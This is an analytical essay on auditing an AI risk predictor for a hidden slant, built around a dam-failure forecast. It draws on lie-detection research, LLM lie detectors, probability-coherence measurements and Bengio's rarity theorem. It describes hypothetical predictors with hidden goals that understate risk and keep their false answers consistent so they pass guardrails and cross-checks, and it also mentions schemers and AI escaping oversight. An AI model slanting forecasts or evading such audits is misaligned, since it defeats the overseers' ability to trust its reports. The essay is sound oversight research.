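Police face a similar problem when they interview suspects separately and compare their stories. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviews research that found lying groups are often as consistent as honest ones, and sometimes more so, although most people assume that liars contradict each other. Liars rehearse a simple story and repeat it, while truth-tellers see no need to prepare and rebuild the event from memory each time, which adds, drops and changes details. People who judged adult suspects by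 their consistency were right only 52.5% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rehearsal helps liars only with questions they expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed the members of pairs who had either had lunch together in a restaurant or were pretending that they had. Lying pairs agreed as well as honest pairs on general questions about what they had done. They agreed less on unexpected questions about where they sat relative to the front door or how long the food took to arrive. The interviewer also had each person draw the restaurant's layout. Agreement on the unexpected questions correctly classified up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers, and the drawings worked best.

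Later results are mixed. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* combined studies of three techniques, including unexpected questions, and found 71% accuracy, against 56% for standard interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that the 71% average mixed statistical analysis of the answers with human judgement. When they separated the two, the statistical analysis was right 78% of the time and the human judges 62%.

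Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) describe that dispute in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* and test interviewers directly. Sixty students fetched box files from across a campus, and another sixty pretended to have done so. The interviewers did no better than chance at spotting the liars, even with unexpected questions, although those questions did help people who read the transcripts later. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars who had planned to install a virus gave answers as plausible and detailed as those of people who had planned to install ordinary software.

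An auditor can analyse a predictor's answers statistically after the fact, which is how the technique has worked best with people. But the method relies on two liars independently making up different details. Two conversations with the same model use the same weights, so they may well produce the same invention, and a predictor with a coherent slant doesn't need to invent anything. Honest pairs of people can also remember the same event, such as a lunch they shared, but honest forecasts have no such memory behind them, and Filbry and colleagues' results show how much they can vary. The difference between honest and dishonest answers could therefore be smaller for predictors than for people.

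Another way to detect lying in people is to ask about facts that follow from their claims. In *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times*, people with a false identity had memorised a date of birth but had to work out the matching zodiac sign, while honest people simply knew theirs. The equivalent for the dam might be to ask how many of 50 dams in exactly this condition would fail within ten years. The honest answer is ten, and the answer that matches the slanted probability is one. A predictor that misstates only its answer to the direct question might answer ten. However, the technique works on people because lying takes effort, which causes delays and mistakes, and this calculation is trivial for an AI system.

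Liars may also learn how the interviews work. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2022 review, lists this among the questions researchers still need to study. A predictor trained on the lie-detection literature would have information about how the interviews work from the start.

### Follow-up questions to language models

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) tried a different kind of unexpected question on the language models of the time. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer when asked normally. By this standard, a predictor that calculates 0.20 and reports 0.02 is lying, but one that answers 0.02 because it lacks the engineer's report is not.

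"How to Catch an AI Liar" describes a lie detector that asks a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, none of them about the lie itself. Some are about lying in general, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Others are simple factual questions, and the rest have no right answer, such as a request to choose yes or no at random. The detector resets the conversation to just after the suspected lie before each question, so the answers to these questions can't influence one another. A simple statistical model then estimates the chance of a lie from the pattern of answers.

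This detector was trained on 70% of a set of 2,560 GPT-3.5 answers, about half of them true and half false, and tested on the other 30%. The scores below use the same scale as those for recognising tests, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Kind of lie | Score |
|---|---|
| Lies on unfamiliar subjects | above 0.99 |
| Lies about one chosen topic | 0.98 |
| Lies to achieve a goal, such as a sale | 0.76 |
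| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

Using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", instead of only its final choice, raised the last score to 0.74. The detector also worked on most of the other models tested, including some trained to lie without being told to, though it scored only 0.46 on one of them.

The closest match to the dam is lying to achieve a goal, tested in 52 role-playing scenarios where nobody told the model to lie but it had a reason to. If the detector's ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with a score of 0.76 would catch 26% of liars while wrongly flagging 5% of honest predictors. A clean result would then lower the chance of a slant only from 5% to 3.9%. With a score of 0.98, it would lower the chance to 0.6%, as much as the anchored check did. But the models that lied about one chosen topic had been instructed to do so in the same conversation,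 and a predictor with a goal from its training would not need such an instruction.

The factual questions did worst on goal-directed lies, scoring 0.53 when they were used alone and the detector saw only the models' final answers. A model that lied to make a sale still answered unrelated questions correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that the detector's ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie again later in the conversation. The detector can therefore miss a model that lies once and then goes back to telling the truth, such as a predictor that misstates only the dam forecast.

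## How coherent current models' probabilities are

The smallest slant a cross-check can detect depends on how consistent an honest predictor's answers are. If honest answers to two versions of a question often differ by a factor of two, an auditor can't treat a difference of that size as suspicious. Researchers measured this consistency in 2025 and 2026 and found that it varied widely between models and between kinds of question.

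### Two routes to one probability

Potash tested whether current models already have a property that LawZero plans to train into its predictor, namely that a direct answer matches the answer rebuilt from its parts. In one test item, a model reads that a textile plant may close by the end of the year. It also reads what three news sources reported about the plant and how often each source was right in the past. Every source is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which. The right probability of closure is 0.307. One of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The two routes agree, because

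0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The model gives five probabilities, each in a separate conversation: the probability of closure, the probabilities that the Gazette is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each of those two cases. The residual is the difference in log-odds between the model's direct probability of closure and the one calculated from the other four.

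Other items ask about a machine with one of three hidden faults or about a claim that is true only if several smaller claims are true. Some items give every rate as a number, and others use only words such as "usually". Each item has an exact right answer, so Potash could measure coherence and accuracy separately. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Correlation of residual with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
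|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 0.55 | 6,700 |
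| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The average gap is 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The top two models are statistically indistinguishable, but both are clearly more coherent than the bottom three.

The average residual depended as much on the kind of item as on the model. No model's average exceeded 0.055 on fault and news items that gave every rate as a number. On multi-part claims described only in words, the average was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A question about a real dam is closer to these claims, because an engineer's report rarely gives all the probabilities a forecaster needs.

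Potash also kept only items whose right answers lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because coherence is trivial near 0 and 1. The dam's honest probability of 0.20 is inside that range, but these residuals are weak evidence of how coherent the models would be for a forecast of 0.001, which is far outside it.

In one set of items, technicians had chosen how to charge each battery, and they mostly used the slow method on batteries from the better production line. The models had to estimate what fraction of the batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. On one item the right answer was 0.605, but DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. GLM made the same kind of mistake. Both models had answered every component question correctly, so the residual exposed the error. A predictor could make the same mistake about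 the dam, because operators tend to raise reservoirs behind dams they believe are strong. The failure rate among those dams may therefore understate the risk of raising this reservoir.

### Noise that averages out and inconsistency that doesn't

A residual can come from two different problems. A model's answers may shift with the wording of the question, so that the residual is positive for one wording and negative for the next. Or its judgments may really conflict, so that the residual stays on the same side of zero however the question is worded. To separate the two, Potash asked some items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...", and calculated

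noise² = average, over questions, of the variance across the three wordings

persistent² = average, over questions, of (mean residual across wordings)² − noise²/3.

The subtraction is needed because the variance of the mean of three residuals still includes a third of the noise variance. After the subtraction, a model that is noisy but otherwise coherent has a persistent residual of about zero.

Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise, but different problems. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so asking several times and averaging would remove much of its inconsistency. Gemini's scatter around values other than zero, and averaging would leave those in place. DeepSeek is an odder case. Half of its residuals are 0.013 or smaller, but it is badly and repeatedly off on a few items, which is why its persistent residual exceeds its mean residual. (The persistent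 figure is a root mean square, which gives large values more weight.)

The persistent part differs from item to item, with little consistent direction. On average across all items, Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 higher than its rebuilt ones, and Gemini's were 0.11 lower. An auditor therefore can't subtract a fixed correction from a model's answers and treat the rest as a slant.

These estimates come from only 83 comparisons, so the intervals in the table are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's persistent residual of 0.00, for example, is compatible with values up to 0.14. The models also ran at different levels of reasoning effort. Grok was set to low to save money, GLM and DeepSeek were set to high because they have no medium setting, and each company defines "medium" differently.

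More reasoning did not make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which a model works through a problem). Because those models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers, with correlations between reasoning length and coherence of −0.08 to 0.13. Telling a predictor to think for longer is therefore an unpromising way to reduce noise in an audit.

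### Which of two conflicting answers to believe

Depending on the model, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. Part of this is arithmetic, since

|residual| ≤ |error of direct answer| + |error of rebuilt answer|.

A residual of 0.5 shows that at least one of the two answers is off by 0.25 or more, but not which one. Potash found that this depends on the model. Among Gemini's 25 most inconsistent answers, the rebuilt answer was nearer the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku's 32. Across all items, the rebuilt answer was nearer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

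If a predictor answers 0.02 for the dam but its probabilities for the parts multiply to 0.20, the auditor can conclude that something is wrong but has no general reason to prefer 0.20. With a model like Haiku, past performance would favour 0.02. But that record comes from honest mistakes, and a predictor with a reason to understate the risk would make different ones. The guardrail can still act on the higher figure without deciding which is right.

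### Less tidy questions

Potash's prompts contained all the evidence the models needed, so each conversation started from the same facts. Forecasts of real events are much less consistent. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it about events that had not yet happened. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its complement had an average squared deviation from 1 of 0.047, so it was typically off by about 0.22. GPT-5.1 is older than the models in the table, but the searches probably also contributed to the inconsistency, since two conversations can find different articles. An auditor can remove this source of disagreement by supplying the dam's complete file with every question.

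Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten runs of the same forecaster. This reduced violations by 42% for sets of outcomes whose probabilities should total 1, and by 53% for events whose probabilities should follow a particular order. If the violations had come only from random noise, averaging would have reduced them by at least two-thirds, so a good part of the inconsistency persisted across runs.

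Paleka and colleagues had priced one identity at a time, but arbitrage can also measure many answers at once. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses linear programming to search every possible combination of bets on a whole set of answers. It limits the total stake to $1 and scores the answers by the largest profit a trader could guarantee. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's next return would fall in a range just below zero, 38.33% for a range just above zero, and 81.67% for the two ranges together. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two, sells a third of a ticket on the combined range, and makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. The profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. The first two probabilities add up to 0.033 less than the third. To close that gap, at least one of the three has to move by 0.011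 or more, and moving each by 0.011 is enough.

For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, fifteen models answered 14 linked questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by profit and by Brier score gave largely the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91).

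Andrews and Sarkar ran most of their further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, and several of the results bear on how to design an audit:

- In 95% of cases the model gave the same answer all five times, so its inconsistencies were hardly random at all, and averaging did little to reduce them.
- Adding questions that linked two stocks or two days made the answers less coherent.
- When all 14 questions came in a single prompt, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would cause.
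- Irrelevant remarks made the answers less coherent, in the worst case by about a factor of ten. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a significant effect.

The last result is a problem for disguised questions. New names, dates and background details make a question about the dam harder to recognise, but they may also make an honest predictor less consistent, in which case the auditor has to allow more disagreement between answers. As a safeguard, the auditor can add the same kind of irrelevant detail to unrelated questions and measure how much the answers change. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends keeping the model's assigned role fixed throughout a set of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

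Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can score those answers yet, but the profits could be calculated immediately. They were 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the next-day profit. An auditor who sets a tolerance using short-range questions may therefore be too strict with an honest ten-year forecast.

Models built to output probabilities can have these problems too. Li and colleagues audited one, the commercial model Jev, and found that its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a total of 1 by 0.064. Randomness between repeated calls would account for only 0.013 of that. When the researchers asked about three mutually exclusive labels in separate questions, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, but they always added up to 1 in a multiple-choice question. The violations were larger where Jev was unsure,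 at 0.142 for answers between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 0.018 for answers within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues didn't test rewordings that leave the meaning unchanged, so some of the 0.064 may come from wording rather than from a failure to handle negation. They also found that the error depends on how they extracted the probability. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the average miss was 0.293 when they used the probability of the first word of its answer, and 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out. The direction of the error also changed. A tolerance is therefore valid only for the extraction method the auditor used to set it.

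A model can appear well calibrated and still give incoherent probabilities, so coherence needs to be measured separately. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models whose confidence appeared well calibrated were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common ways of improving calibration did not reduce these violations.

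### How models revise their answers

The dam audit also depends on how a predictor responds to evidence such as the seepage alarm. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared how far a piece of evidence moved a model's log-odds with how far the model's own likelihoods implied it should move them. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with almost 15 billion parameters. It rose steadily with model size, and across all the models its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91.

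Every model updated its probabilities too little in response to evidence. The Qwen model's log-odds moved only 0.48 times as far as its likelihoods implied. Suppose a predictor with this fault is otherwise honest about the dam. An alarm should multiply the odds of failure by 12, raising the probability from 0.20 to 0.75. This predictor multiplies the odds by only 12^0.48 ≈ 3.3, which raises the probability to 0.45.

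Some identities would barely detect this underreaction to evidence. With no alarm, the predictor lowers its probability of failure from 0.20 to 0.142, when the correct value is 0.095. The weighted average of its two revised answers is 0.16 × 0.45 + 0.84 × 0.142 = 0.19, which is close enough to 0.20 to pass the expected evidence check. Checking Bayes' rule reveals the error. The probability of an alarm times the probability of failure given an alarm is 0.16 × 0.45 = 0.072, but it should equal the probability of failure times the probability of an alarm given failure, which is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12.

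Imran and colleagues tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and none with more than about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to current systems. Fluri and colleagues had found almost no improvement on Bayes' rule between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, though they used a different measure.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of getting language models to use evidence. Some produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately, so reasoning correctly from them can make an answer worse. An auditor who insisted on coherence could therefore reject an inconsistent answer that was more accurate.

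### Noise as a tolerance

This noise would not hide a misstatement of the full amount by a predictor that misstates only the target. The misstatement would produce a residual of 2.51, which would be very unusual even for Haiku, whose residuals when it answers honestly have a standard deviation of about 0.73 from noise and persistent inconsistency together.

Smaller slants are harder to catch. The honest answer about the dam is 0.20, and the table gives the highest false answer that an auditor would catch at least 80% of the time while wrongly accusing 5% of honest predictors. It assumes that the predictor answers the component questions honestly and that residuals follow a bell curve with the spread that Potash measured.

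| Model | One wording | Average of ten wordings | Unlimited wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.138 | 0.165 | 0.170 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.061 | 0.132 | 0.160 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.057 | 0.101 | 0.111 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.095 |

When each question is asked in only one wording, GLM and Gemini are about equally hard to check. Adding rewordings helps much more with GLM, because most of its inconsistency is noise. The auditor could not reliably catch an answer of 0.15 from Gemini with any number of rewordings.

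A predictor can avoid a large residual by slanting both the steps and the total towards failure. Suppose the auditor asks a disguised version of each of the five steps, which the predictor answers honestly, and compares each answer with the one given to the undisguised version. Potash's noise figures are a reasonable guide to how much these pairs should differ, because they also describe the gap between two numbers, in that case a direct answer and a rebuilt one.

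If the predictor lowers the log-odds of each step by 0.16, the noise of the steadiest model, each step's probability falls from 0.725 to 0.692 and the forecast falls from 0.20 to 0.158. If it lowers them by 0.5, which is typical of the noise in Grok, Gemini and GLM, each step's probability falls to 0.615 and the forecast to 0.088. It has to lower them by about 0.77 to get the forecast below the guardrail's 5% limit.

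An auditor who checks the steps one at a time, with a tolerance that lets 95% of honest predictors pass all five comparisons, has only a 39% chance of catching a shift as small as the noise. Averaging the five gaps raises that chance to 72% at the same rate of false accusations, because it partly cancels the noise without cancelling a slant. The next table uses the averaging method.

| Shift at each step, in log-odds | Resulting forecast | Caught if noise is 0.16 | Caught if noise is 0.50 |
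|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.158 | 72% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.088 | over 99% | 72% |
| 0.77 | 0.050 | over 99% | 96% |

So even with a fairly noisy model, a slant spread over the steps is hard to hide if it is large enough to open the gate. But this works only if the predictor doesn't recognise the disguised questions and so answers them honestly.

Noise in real forecasts probably lies between the two columns. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system that ran five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the five answers to a question averaged 0.041. Near a probability of 0.20, that is about 0.26 in log-odds, and the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.36. When different runs included the same consideration in different words, in 86% of cases they agreed on whether it raised or lowered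 the probability.

### What greater capability changes

Models' probabilities are likely to become more coherent. The newest large models in Potash's study are already nearly coherent on simple items, and researchers have begun to treat coherence as a training goal. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes limits on Dutch books as a training objective, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their measure of profit as a reward. LawZero's design penalizes inconsistency from the start.

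Less noise would let an auditor set a tighter tolerance. As noise falls from 0.50 to 0.16, the chance of catching the smallest shift in the table rises from 18% to 72%. Disagreements that an auditor must now attribute to noise would become good evidence that something is wrong.

A capable predictor can also keep false forecasts consistent with each other. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* argues that this is difficult, because the forecasts would each have to be defensible and yet "all be wrong together, in a coordinated direction." As evidence, it reports a test of nine forecasting agents built on recent models, in which an AI reviewer looked for conflicts among each agent's forecasts and repaired them. Agents that needed less repair tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 over 1,430 questions. The repairs improved every agent's average score,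 but only four of the nine gains were statistically significant.

The argument is persuasive for ordinary errors, which have many separate causes. It is much weaker for a slant that follows Jeffrey's rule, because all the other errors follow from a single wrong number and so are consistent with each other. We can't tell from nine agents with ordinary errors how often such a slant occurs.

Current agents seldom violate the identities of probability outright, but FutureSearch's reviewer looks for other problems too. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These are coherent, but together they imply that if Russia invades another European country, it will almost certainly be Austria. A reviewer could object in the same way to the coherent predictor's answer of 18% for the dam's last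 step towards collapse. That objection would rest on knowledge of dams rather than the laws of probability, so it would depend on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer built on the same model as the predictor might find 18% reasonable.

This example combines the two effects of capability, using invented rates. Suppose 5% of predictors are slanted and answer 0.10 for the dam instead of 0.20. Some of them misstate only that answer, and the rest adjust all their other answers to match. The auditor compares the direct answer with the rebuilt one and sets the tolerance so that 95% of honest predictors pass. "Noisy" and "steady" correspond to Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol with one wording. The table shows the chance that a predictor is slanted if it passes and if it fails.

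| Predictors | Slanted ones that adjust everything | Chance of slant after a pass | Chance of slant after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 10% | 3.4% | 28% |
| Steady | 10% | 0.5% | 49% |
| Noisy | 90% | 4.8% | 8% |
| Steady | 90% | 4.5% | 13% |

Less noise makes the check far more informative if few slanted predictors can adjust all their related answers, but it hardly matters if most can, and the auditor then learns almost nothing from a pass. Greater capability probably moves predictors from the first row towards the last, which makes a pass less informative than it was at the beginning, even though the tolerance is much tighter.

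Current models still seem to be some way from the last row. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested often contradicted themselves between conversations. But none of the models in these measurements had been given a reason to misstate a forecast. The results show how often honest predictors fail, which an auditor needs to know to set a tolerance. To estimate how often slanted predictors pass, researchers would have to train a model to understate one risk and then measure how well its other answers fit that estimate.

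## Whether more cross-checks make a hidden slant less likely

Nobody knows how often training produces a slanted predictor, and the 5% in the earlier examples was invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm, because such harm would take many false answers that fit together. Cross-checking seems to extend this protection to a single forecast. If the guardrail approves the higher reservoir only when fifty other answers support the dam forecast, a dishonest predictor has to slant all fifty-one answers, which ought to be much rarer than slanting one.

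### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The argument concerns a harm the designers specify in advance, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a fixed amount, compared with never answering. Both probabilities of harm come from the honest posterior, not from the predictor.

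Bengio and colleagues assume that such a harm requires either many understatements of risk or very large ones. The guardrail checks every release, so a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger at each important step, often across many users. LawZero describes this as coordinated dishonesty sustained across many separate answers.

Their next premise is that such patterns are rare among predictors that are equally wrong overall. Training is meant to reduce a number called the loss, which in this design measures how far the predictor's answers are from the honest posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands of loss. Predictors in the same band can be wrong in many different ways, nearly all of which have nothing to do with the harm. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025)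 illustrated this with the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about a hundred good moves in a row, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^-200.

The last premise is that training doesn't select for the dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues require that no part of training reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and, less obviously, choosing among saved versions of a predictor by their accuracy after release. A version that calls risky dams safe could score well on that measure, since most risky dams hold.

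Even rewarding a predictor for accurate forecasts would be dangerous if the reward covered future events. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a system could gain by lying now to get more computing power, or by making the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. He proposes training the predictor only on how well it explains existing data. It can still answer questions about the consequences of its own answers, as long as those consequences never feed back into the same training run.

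### A symmetry that training should respect

Bengio and colleagues also define this requirement, which they call consequence-invariance, mathematically. Possible futures can be relabelled without changing the past or any starting probability. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike. A training process biased toward one of two equally likely futures would fail this test, because swapping the futures would reverse the bias.

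In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. Releasing a forecast of the next step affects which way the marker goes. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the marker towards +10 from one side must pull it equally towards −10 from the other. It therefore can't steer the marker to +10 from everywhere. But it can steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image, and they note that the symmetry gives no protection there.

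The protection is also limited for the dam, because the rule doesn't cover swapping the outcomes "holds" and "fails". The evidence makes holding four times as likely as failing, so that swap would change the probabilities. The rule applies to the training process and is meant to remove any signal that would favour dangerous predictors. It doesn't require a partly trained predictor to be symmetric, since almost any imperfect predictor makes lopsided errors.

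### The theorem

Theorem 5.26 in their paper combines these premises. At every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band at the start of training, when the network's weights are random.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within any band.

Training can raise the dangerous fraction in any band to at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher than that. For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that fraction by at most a factor of 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

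Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem assumes only that C is finite, which guarantees little. If R were one in a trillion and C were a trillion, the bound would be 1. The argument therefore works only if C is small as well as R.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do without incredible luck. Random networks are a favourable starting point because they can be set up to answer close to 0.5 on everything, and a network that gives the dam a 50% chance of failing can't get the plan past a 5% limit. But Bengio said in the same interview that the guarantee applies only to predictors trained from scratch and would be lost if LawZero fine-tuned an existing model. Fine-tuning is one of the ways LawZero plans to build early versions. An existing model may already have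 goals, so the dangerous fraction could be large from the start.

The theorem also may not cover a slant that comes from the training data or the prior, because it measures the predictor's error against the posterior that training aims for, which depends on both. If the data lack the engineer's report of cracks, or the prior makes dam failures too unlikely, that posterior may itself be 0.02 for the dam, and a predictor that answers 0.02 then has no error. Of the three causes of a slant discussed earlier, only the hidden goal clearly makes the predictor depart from that posterior.

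### What a count of possibilities can prove

The fact that a kind of network is rare before training doesn't by itself show that training will avoid it. Networks that forecast well are also astronomically rare among random networks, yet training produces them because each update moves the network towards better forecasts. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments from rarity to the creationist argument that life could not have found working proteins at random because they are such a tiny fraction of possible proteins. Evolution doesn't search at random, because natural selection keeps whatever works.

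People have also used counting to reach the opposite conclusion about AI, that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that pretend to share human goals while pursuing their own. They argue that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises this argument. Bengio and colleagues instead count dangerous predictors and find few. Both counts need a further argument about which systems training favours.

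Bengio and colleagues make that argument through C. Training favours accurate and consistent predictors, but nothing in it directly identifies the dangerous ones. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that affects training, such as the size of their gradients (which determine how training changes the weights). Bengio and colleagues expect any such effect to be small compared with the rarity of the dangerous patterns, though they don't prove it.

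### Ten thousand errors

One example of a rare harm involves a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were initially well. To cause it, the chatbot would probably have to influence each user gradually over a long period, and the guardrail would have to wrongly approve many of the chatbot's replies.

Suppose there are 100 users and 100 critical replies for each, so the predictor has to make 10,000 errors in the dangerous direction. If 1 in 100 predictors in a loss band makes any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

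0.01^10,000 = 10^-20,000.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1 in 100 figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent. R is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, regardless of how those errors are related.

Suppose some predictors don't recognise a particular way of making people dependent on a chatbot. They would approve it with the first user and with the hundredth, so a single mistaken belief could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a billion had that belief, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a billion. That is still small, but it is 10^19,991 times as large as 10^-20,000.

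### The case for adding questions

The theorem concerns harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause, so a false forecast about one dam seems to fall outside it. Cross-checking could bring the forecast within the theorem. Suppose the operator raises the reservoir only if the predictor's direct answer is below 5% and its answers about the five steps towards failure support that figure. A predictor slanted towards approval would then have to give six false answers to get the plan approved. With the same illustrative figures, the chance of six independent errors is 0.01^6, or one in a trillion.

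The auditor doesn't need to know any of the right answers to use cross-checks. Training doesn't need to change either, because the guardrail can run the extra checks afterwards. As long as a failed check blocks the plan, and blocking it is safe, adding a check can never increase the fraction of predictors that get a dangerous plan approved.

The extra questions would also mean that a deliberate lie needs many false answers that fit together, making it more like the behaviour Bengio and colleagues describe. If their rarity argument holds for thousands of harmful replies to chatbot users, it might seem to hold for fifty false answers about a dam.

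### One number behind many answers

All fifty answers can be false and still agree with each other, because a coherent slant requires only one wrong number, the chance that the dam will fail. The other false answers follow from that number, so a longer audit adds false answers without requiring a second wrong number.

This objection follows from the paper's own premises and doesn't come from a published critic of the theorem. Critics of LawZero's approach have raised other objections. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, for example, objects to an earlier version of the proposal partly because a predictor asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it.

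A simple model shows how much the objection matters. Suppose that a share c of predictors compute all their answers about the dam from one internal number, and that this number is far enough too low in 1 of every 100 of them. The other predictors make a separate error on each answer, also with a chance of 1 in 100. The fraction of predictors that get all k answers wrong in the dangerous direction is then

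0.01c + (1 − c) × 0.01^k.

| Answers that must all be false | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 198 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 1 in 10^100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |

If no predictors share a number across answers, each extra question makes a successful lie a hundred times rarer. But if even 1% do, extra questions add almost no benefit after the first few. If c is the fraction of predictors that share a number, extra questions can make a successful lie at most 1/c times rarer, which is 100 times in the third column and only 2 times in the last. As predictors get better at consistent reasoning, c probably rises, so extra questions help less.

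Anchors, by contrast, can force a predictor that misstates one number to misstate a second. If the overall alarm rate is anchored, for example, a predictor that answers 0.02 for failure must also misstate the alarm rate among sound dams, by about the amount needed to keep its answers consistent.

The likelihood of a hidden slant depends on how many separate false beliefs it would require. A single false belief about a dam may be enough to slant the answers to fifty questions about it. If the questions were instead about fifty dams with unrelated risks, slanting every answer would require fifty separate false beliefs, and multiplying their probabilities would be reasonable. But a general false belief, such as that all dams are safer than they are, would slant all fifty answers at once.

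### How the paper counts deviations

The paper's appendix treats this more carefully than the chatbot example does. It defines the number of errors that matter as the effective number of independent deviations needed to produce the harm, so a coherent slant about one dam counts as one deviation, however many questions the auditor asks.

The appendix also works out a simple case. Imagine that a predictor's errors can point in d independent directions, of which m matter for the harm, and that errors of a given total size are equally likely to point any way. On average, the harmful directions then contain a fraction m/d of the total squared error. The fraction of predictors in which they contain a much larger share, v, is at most

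exp(−(d/2) · D), where D = (m/d) ln((m/d)/v) + (1 − m/d) ln((1 − m/d)/(1 − v)).

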